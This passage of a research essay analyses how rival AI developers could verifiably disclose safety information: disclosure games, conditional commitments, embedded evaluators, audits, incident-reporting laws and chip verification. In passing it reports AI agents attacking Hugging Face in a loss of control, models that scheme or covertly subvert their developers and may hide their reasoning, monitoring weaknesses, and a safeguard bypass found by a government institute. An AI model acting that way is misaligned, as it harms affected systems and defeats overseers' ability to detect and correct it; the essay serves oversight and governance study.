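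3. Others read silence as 1.5, the average of the remaining two levels. Level 2 discloses.
4. Only level 1 is silent, so its silence reveals its level.

Nobody had to force these developers to be open. Each was trying to avoid being mistaken for something worse.

Rivals in the running example need less detail, because they only need to know whether the chance of restraint is above two-thirds. Suppose the five levels correspond to chances of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, so rivals race against a developer that stays silent. Developers at the top two levels disclose to prevent this, and the others gain nothing by disclosing. But if every chance were 10 points higher, the average would be 70 per cent, and rivals would hold back without any disclosure. Nobody would then have a reason to disclose. Two of the five levels would still fall short of two-thirds, so developers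 in a moderately trusting industry could stay uninformed about the least reliable among them.

### What keeps developers silent

Disclosing usually sets a developer back, since it may have to pay for outside tests, delay a release or take researchers off other work. Suppose this setback is equal to losing 0.75 of a level. Developers at levels 4 and 5 still disclose, because they keep 3.25 and 4.25, more than the 3 that others assume of a silent developer. Once they disclose, that assumption falls to 2, so a developer at level 3 also discloses and keeps 2.25. The assumption then falls to 1.5, but a developer at level 2 would keep only 1.25 by disclosing, so those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent. If the setback were more than 2 levels, nobody would disclose.

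If others had assumed from the start that any silent developer was at level 1, a developer at level 2 would have gained by disclosing even at a cost of 0.75. An industry norm of assuming the worst about silent developers can therefore lead some to disclose information that they would withhold under a more charitable norm.

Silence is also harder to interpret when a developer may have nothing to disclose, a problem the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each developer has a 50 per cent chance of having no test results, whatever its level. Others rate a silent developer at about 2.6, because it may not have tested. Developers at levels 1 and 2 therefore stay silent, while those at levels 3 to 5 disclose any results they have. If only one developer in ten lacks results, the rating for silence falls to about 1.7, and developers at level 2 with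 results disclose them too. Regular testing across the industry would thus make silence stronger evidence of a low level.

Developers can also choose which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who starts out knowing nothing, picks its tests in private and then decides which results to show. Suppose a safe model passes a certain kind of test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe model 30 per cent. One pass on a test that everyone knew about in advance triples the odds that the model is safe. But if the developer can secretly run five such tests and publish a single pass, an unsafe model will pass at least once 83 per cent of the time and a safe one almost always. The published pass, though genuine, raises the odds by only a fifth. For a pass to be stronger evidence, rivals would need to know every test the developer ran, or agree on the test beforehand.

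Unravelling also depends on an audience that is suspicious of silence. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) compared verifiable messages with cheap talk in an experiment. People responded to the rules broadly as theory predicts, but not everyone did. If half the audience takes silence to mean an average level of 3 and the other half correctly takes it to mean 1.5, a developer at level 2 can stay silent and receive an average rating of 2.25, which is better than the 2 it would get by disclosing. Customers and investors are more likely to make this mistake than rival developers, who can employ people to work out what silence means.

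### When rivals can use what they learn

A developer may not want to disclose how safe it is if the evidence also reveals how it trains its models. Suppose only the developer at level 5 loses anything by revealing its methods, and it loses 3 because its safety method is so valuable. Levels 3 and 4 disclose, while levels 1, 2 and 5 stay silent. Others rate all three silent developers at 2.7, their average level. Level 5 accepts that rating because disclosing would leave it with only 2. As a result, others can't distinguish the safest developer from the most dangerous.

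*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases in which the audience would exploit full knowledge of the sender. For example, an employer who learned the lowest wage a worker would accept might offer no more than that. The paper finds that, in some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves the sender worse off than having none. A company in that position might prefer that nobody could check its claims.

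Learning about a rival's capability can lead a developer to speed up or slow down. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability, which raises the risk of disaster. Disclosure by the rival could reduce that spending. In other models the paper cites, a developer that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. But a developer that wrongly believed it was well ahead might speed up if it learned that its rival was equally capable. So a developer that wants to slow a race may do better to prove its safety than its capability, if it can prove its safety without revealing how capable it is.

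### Have AI developers unravelled?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard published since 2023, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and business. As a rough test, most companies should score close to 100 if disclosure has few downsides and everyone treats silence as bad news. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024.

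Part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. But a low average in any year is hard to reconcile with full unravelling. Wan and colleagues also found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so this omission makes other published results harder to trust.

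Companies that don't disclose are also not necessarily the ones least interested in safety. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers had to prepare the reports for the other six, which included xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and publishes long reports on its models, so a rival would probably be wrong to take Anthropic's failure to submit a report as a sign of recklessness.

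The index is an imperfect test because it measures openness in general. A company may keep quiet about its training data for fear of copyright claims and still be open about dangerous capabilities. The results are consistent with companies weighing the downsides of disclosure item by item. If so, a rival cannot assume that every undisclosed item hides bad news.

### When a rival raises the alarm

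A developer that discovers a danger has a different problem, because it wants others to believe bad news. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, studies two competing laboratories that each have a private early warning system, meaning tests or monitoring that should reveal a danger before it does harm. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

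A warning looks manipulative because the laboratory that gives it may benefit if its rival slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that a laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence can destroy trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves.

Some invented numbers show why being close matters. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a risk is serious. An honest A would warn of a serious risk 90 per cent of the time and give a false alarm about a minor one 10 per cent of the time. A manipulative A would always warn, inflating the evidence if the risk was minor. B thinks A is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, and has some chance of spotting inflated evidence. If B examines the warning and finds nothing wrong, its belief depends on how good it is at checking:

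| Chance that B would spot inflated evidence | B's belief that the risk is serious |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 100% | 89% |

The second half of the improvement in B's ability to check warnings raises its belief in them twice as much as the first half. If B would slow down only when it was at least two-thirds sure of the danger, it would need to be able to spot about 70 per cent of inflated warnings. A developer several months behind may not have a model capable enough to reproduce the leader's result. It would then have most reason to suspect a trick when the leader had seen something new.

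The other main finding is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its present state even after conditions have changed enough that it would settle into a different one if it started again. The laboratories in the model are already racing, and they set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. For example, each might be willing to start the safety project at a 20 per cent risk of disaster if the other did too, but only at 60 per cent if it had to go first. If a warning raised both their estimates from 10 to 40 per cent, neither would start the project.

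An accident would be harder to dismiss than a private test result, but it may not be enough to slow the race either. In the race to AGI modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly everything, so a limited disaster does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first. Under some beliefs about the rival, it even speeds up the race. A disaster helps if it changes the payoffs, for example by prompting governments to introduce liability rules.

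Developers responded to the attack on Hugging Face with more restraint than one would expect in a pure winner-take-all race, though by early December they had not agreed on any common limit to speed. The attack was unusually easy to verify because it hit another company's systems. If one developer had seen a danger only in its own laboratory, another would have far less to check.

### Revealing secrets only to a rival that is bound

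DiGiovanni and Clifton, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, look for a way to share evidence even when a rival could exploit it. In their main example, two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers to divide the land but doesn't know how strong country 2 is. If country 2 is strong, it could let inspectors in to prove it and get a better offer. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would not attack on a guess, because it would lose more if it guessed wrong than it would gain if it guessed right. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and if country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war.

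A developer could have to choose between persuading a rival and keeping a training method secret. Suppose developer A has evidence that would persuade developer B to hold back, so that each would get a payoff of 4 instead of 2. The evidence also reveals a training method that B could use to take 3 from A. If B would use it, sharing the evidence would leave A with 1, which is less than the 2 it gets when both race. A therefore withholds the evidence, and both race.

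DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for each party to make a binding commitment whose terms depend on the other's commitment. It works as follows:

1. Each party commits to what it will reveal and what it will do, given what the other has committed to.
2. If the commitments match, both parties reveal their information and carry out the agreed plan.
3. If one party has committed to something else, the other reveals nothing to it and acts to hold down its payoff.

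Developer A would then show developer B its evidence only if B was already bound not to exploit the training method. B could not get the evidence by pretending to agree, because A's commitment would take effect only if B's real commitment met A's terms.

The paper proves that this arrangement can support any achievable outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, where no party could do better without another doing worse. Ordinary disclosure doesn't guarantee this, as the war example shows. Letting the parties make conditional commitments about their actions doesn't help either if they can't also verify one another's private information.

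If the commitments must match exactly, two parties who are both willing to cooperate might describe the plan in different words, and their commitments would then require them to punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a version for computer programs that can read and simulate one another. Each program checks whether the other would disclose and cooperate with it, and if so, does the same. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε.

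A developer that cheats can expect to gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) from that small opening, where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If *u* is 5 and ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.1, far less than the 1 point that an untrustworthy developer gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

### What the result assumes

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each party must be able to prove its private information in a way that nobody can forge. Each must also be able to see the other's commitment and know that it governs the other's behaviour. Backing out after learning a secret must be impossible. The parties must start from the same probabilities and, if their plan involves joint random choices, have a trustworthy source of randomness. Even then, the theorem establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, so parties that favour different plans could still fail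 to reach one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's human institutions and AI systems do not meet this standard, and present it as an ideal for future AI agents. Reading an agent's code might expose its secrets before it had agreed to share them. To prevent this, they suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but may report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) still warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that independently built commitments may be incompatible.

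The closest a company can come to binding itself is to sign a contract with a penalty, since it has no source code that determines how it will act. The contract works only if the other party can detect a breach. If A's training method is worth 3 to B and A has a 50 per cent chance of finding out that B used it, the penalty has to exceed 6 to deter B. B's engineers cannot unlearn the method, so the contract has to deter misuse for as long as the method is valuable. A trusted auditor could avoid some of these problems by reading A's evidence and telling B only the conclusion.

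A contract that protected A's secrets would be a fairly ordinary commercial agreement. If it also required both developers to hold back, a court would have the clear evidence of an agreement that Felstead warns about.

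## What can AI developers verifiably disclose today?

A trusted auditor can tell developer B something useful about developer A only if A has evidence that an auditor can check. What A has depends on B's question:

| What B wants to know | Who can check it, and how | How soon B could learn it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A's models can do | Anyone can test a released model. Outside testers can test an unreleased one if A lets them. | Weeks to months | Models A keeps back, and abilities the tests fail to bring out |
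| How much computing power A uses, and for what | Satellite images and building permits give the rough size of a data centre. Only A, its cloud provider or an inspector can see what the chips do. | Months for size; no routine check of use | The purpose of the work |
| Whether A follows its safety rules | Evaluators or auditors working inside A | Months | Whatever their contract excludes |
| Whether A has had an incident | The victim, a regulator or outside investigators | Days for a regulator, weeks for rivals | Incidents that never leave A's own systems |
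| What A intends | Nobody directly. Evaluators can compare A's plans with what it then does. | Only afterwards | Plans that change |

Except for released models, B depends almost entirely on access that A grants or a law compels.

### From verifiable claims to assurance levels

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed ten mechanisms to help developers make claims about their work that outsiders can verify. These include outside audits, a shared record of incidents, software that logs how a developer built a system, and precise measurement of computing power. A claim such as "We trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations this year" is specific enough to check if someone has the records, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

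*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on which Brundage also worked, argues that publishing more cannot be enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors therefore need deep access and must keep what they see secure. The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, much like the outside tests developers already arrange. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, and their conclusions would hold even if the developer tried to deceive them.

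A rival has good reason to care about the level of assurance an audit provides. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that developer B is trustworthy. An audit clears every trustworthy developer, but it also clears 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones, because developers control what the auditor sees. If B passes, A's estimate rises to only 53 per cent. If A will hold back only when its estimate is at least two-thirds, the audit has to catch at least two out of three untrustworthy developers.

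### Testing models that nobody can buy

The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Rivals who tested only OpenAI's products would not have come across it.

Developers have begun to let outsiders test their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before an answer. METR gave each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public facts it could publish. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. Rivals could therefore read about one another's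 unreleased models in a common format, but about two months after the tests.

The terms for testing a single model can be more restrictive. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of its post, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything.

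Evaluators have published findings unwelcome to developers. In a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions. A reader who saw only Anthropic's report might have trusted it more than was warranted.

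It is harder for outsiders to confirm that a developer has fixed a fault than to find the fault. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so rivals had only the company's word for the repair.

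Even thorough testing of the finished model may come too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, wants outsiders to assess the training run as well. They would examine checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the rewards that shaped the model's behaviour, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

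### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

An assessment of that kind requires someone inside the company. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their five conditions are:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on what they find.
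2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and they are free to report disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Developers may redact only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only for a limited time while they review the text.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such a conclusion.
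5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Developers may withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories presented these as minimum terms that someone should standardise and enforce. No one had the power to enforce them in September, so each evaluator had to negotiate its own contract.

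### What the contracts allow

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The two most detailed arrangements compare as follows:

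| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, with company hardware and office space | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved employees |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and free contact with other employees |
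| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about gaps | It can publicly question a redaction | It can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms come closer to the fifth condition, but they exclude model architecture. Some safety researchers worry about new designs that would let models reason at length without writing much of it down. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may find it harder to judge whether a model is doing this.

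OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

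Except for METR's agreement with OpenAI, the other agreements are narrower still. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

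### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is to test four statements about OpenAI's models. Subversion here means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

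This follows the approach Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020, since each statement could turn out to be false. A rival can also see from the four items what Apollo will not examine, such as the speed of OpenAI's research.

As the third claim shows, a review can find no attempts at subversion even if some occurred. Suppose Apollo examined 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempts. It could then be 95 per cent confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 3 records in 10,000. If OpenAI had a million such records, there could still be up to 300 attempts, or 600 if Apollo could recognise only half of all attempts. A reader therefore needs to know how many records Apollo examined and how it chose them, as well as the result.

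The fourth claim matters for the same reason. If models can hide their reasoning, a search of the records would find little evidence of subversion whether or not the models had attempted it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo cannot publish an employee's claim, such as that OpenAI skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim.

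### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have to be willing to talk to evaluators. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

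OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 9 October, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it had not approved the messaging app Signal for such conversations, but that the researchers' use of it was not the only reason for the firings.

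The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says he spoke to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the attack, on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press.

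OpenAI keeps the details of its investigation private, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The dispute may harm evaluation whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. If an employee did pass secrets to an outside researcher, developers have a reason to restrict the contact that evaluators need. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors, which would help with both problems.

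Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that three fired safety researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning outside auditors. OpenAI signed its four agreements the following month, but Korbak judged that the company had quietly retreated from employee-like access.

### Who pays, and who reads the findings?

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR could therefore lose access, though not fees, if it criticises a developer.

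Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has more at stake. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties seem to conflict with the Forum's first condition. Goodfire's case is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests the company values its independence.

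Who pays an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution, so auditors have more room to be lenient. Developers could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

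Under their contracts, evaluators give a fuller account to the company under review than to its rivals, who mostly see only what is published. Rivals should give less weight to favourable reports from evaluators who need permission to publish, because an unfavourable report might never have appeared.

METR could tell rivals more, because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could ask both the same question and publish the answers together, much like the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. But developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors, and they have more reason to worry when an evaluator works for two of them.

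### Six days inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was a test of whether outsiders could check a developer's account of an incident. OpenAI investigated the attack and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Three outsiders also spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. Two came from METR, and the third was Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

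Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined records of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July. It was published on 26 August, 44 days after that period ended. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the investigation's conclusions. This gave rivals much better evidence than a company statement, because three named people had examined the records and could have said if something essential was missing.

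But OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry, and people inside the company disagreed about its scope. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak feared that METR would not get enough access.

METR has since described what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
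- see complete records of the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

To go even deeper, investigators would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. A rival would want to know the result, because it may train its own models in a similar way. Six days of reading records can show a lot about what agents did, but much less about why training produced agents that would do it.

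A separate pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents, and the researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Readers of the summary therefore have less reason for confidence than readers of the incident report, even though the researchers had deep access.

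### Legal duties to disclose

Outsiders can investigate an incident only if they hear about it. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even partly right, rivals had heard of only a small share of the incidents.

Some disclosure is now compulsory:

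- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, which has to state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.
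- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess their risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These deadlines are much shorter than the 44 days that the outside report on Hugging Face took, but the required reports go to governments. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A rival might learn from a summary that a developer had lost control of a model, but not which developer or how it happened.

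The definitions also leave gaps. In California, a loss of control that causes death or injury counts as a critical safety incident, as do some kinds of deception by a model, but an attack that damages only computers may not.

A published framework gives rivals firmer evidence, because a company risks a fine if it makes a materially misleading statement about how it follows its framework. But the company writes the framework itself, and if the framework doesn't include a promise to slow down, rivals can't infer from the company's compliance whether it would.

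### What can chips prove?

Training a frontier model takes a lot of specialised chips, so a limit on speed might be set as a limit on computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40 per cent of capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶, the threshold at which California's law applies, in about 29 days. If the developer secretly used only 5 per cent of the chips, it would need 19 months. Inspectors can therefore miss some chips and still make a large training run hard to hide.

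There are three main ways to check how a developer uses its chips, and the simplest is to keep records. A cloud provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and could confirm this to an auditor. But the provider may not know what the customer computes.

A second method is attestation. Some chips are built with a secret key, which they use to sign a statement about their software and settings. The receiver can check the signature with the manufacturer. Nvidia has offered this feature on its data-centre chips since the H100. Cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with the machine that handles their data.

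Verification between rivals is harder because the developer being checked has the machine and may want to tamper with it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment could intercept data between a processor and its memory, extract secret keys and use them to forge attestations. A suspicious rival could rely on attestations only if someone guarded or sealed the hardware.

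The third method is inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each one. The inspectors could check the developer's answer by repeating short stretches of the training. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

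In their review *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. States could eventually combine the approaches so that a failure in one would not matter much, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. In July 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

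Even with better chips, an evaluator could not tell from the number of operations whether a developer had built a stronger model or run a safety experiment. A developer that finds a more efficient method can also make progress without using more computing power. Anthropic's 14-day limit on research with a new model exempts safety work, so an evaluator checking compliance would have to read the experiments.

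### Checking a secret without revealing it

Developers keep some evidence from evaluators, as Anthropic does with its model architecture, because it could help competitors.

A trusted intermediary can see the evidence and pass on only the conclusion, but secrets can then leak from the intermediary too. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key from a researcher's compromised machine and used it to run an AI company's model. The key had no spending limit, partly because METR was not paying for its use. METR revoked the researcher's access and found no sign that the thief had obtained anything else. The theft was minor compared with the loss of a model or a training method, but developers will consider it when deciding whether to admit evaluators.

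Developers can reduce the risk by granting access in stages. Anthropic has three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. They have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

An evaluator can move up a tier as the company comes to trust it. This resembles starting with small stakes and has a similar weakness, because rivals may need the third tier's evidence long before an evaluator reaches it.

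Secure rooms let evaluators examine sensitive material that must not leave the building. In OpenAI's summer pilot, two researchers used the company's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. These rules make leaks less likely, but an escort may make employees less candid.

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a person with the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced certain test results while keeping the model secret. But these proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that rate, proving the results of a test that needed 1,000 passes would take about ten days, and frontier models are much larger. The proof also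 would not show that the test was a good one, or that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere.

### Dated plans as evidence of intentions

A much simpler cryptographic tool could help developers show what they had planned. When Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run by six weeks, outsiders had no way to check the original date. The company could have kept its schedule secret but published in advance a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the document. If it had then released the schedule in November, anyone could have checked it against the fingerprint, which would not have matched if even one date had been changed.

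A dishonest developer could publish fingerprints of several schedules and later reveal whichever one suited it. To prevent this, a registry could accept only one schedule from each developer at a time. Since a fingerprint shows only that a document existed, an embedded evaluator could check that the developer's staff were working to that schedule. Even with both checks, a rival would not know whether the developer would keep to a slower schedule once it could gain by going faster.

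## Can verifiable disclosure take the place of shared history?

Rivals can see from a developer's long record of restraint how it behaves when it could gain by racing. A developer without such a record can still let them verify how fast it is working now by admitting an embedded evaluator. Whether this can replace the record depends on what the rivals need the record for. They may want to judge the developer's type, to predict which equilibrium it will choose, to be sure it has something to lose, or to practise working together.

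### Making bad faith unprofitable

Monitoring reveals little about whether a developer is trustworthy. If developer B holds back while an evaluator is watching, it may be trustworthy, or it may be waiting for the evaluator to leave. But monitoring can make B's trustworthiness matter less, because it reduces what an untrustworthy developer can gain.

Suppose developer B is untrustworthy, so racing alone is worth 5 to it. An evaluator has an even chance of catching B before its racing has any effect. If B is caught, developer A races too and both get 2. Trying to race alone is then worth 3.5 to B on average, less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. A one-third chance of detection would remove the temptation, since 5 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.

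Monitoring also protects a developer that holds back while its rival races. That developer now gets 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. With these payoffs, an untrustworthy developer holds back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too, which is the same threshold a trustworthy developer has without monitoring. With monitoring, the trustworthy developer's threshold falls to two-fifths.

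B's decision to accept monitoring can itself be informative, because a developer that means to hold back loses little by admitting an evaluator, while one that means to race loses the chance to do so in secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a state close to a decisive military advantage through AI wants to reassure a rival that might attack first. One signal it considers is tying one's hands, which means making it damaging to break a promise later. An evaluator ties a developer's hands only while the developer has to keep the evaluator, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months.

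### Two companies and a moving threshold

Detection also has to be quick enough for the rival to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study how quick it has to be. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from stopping (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). Unlike in their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can start again.

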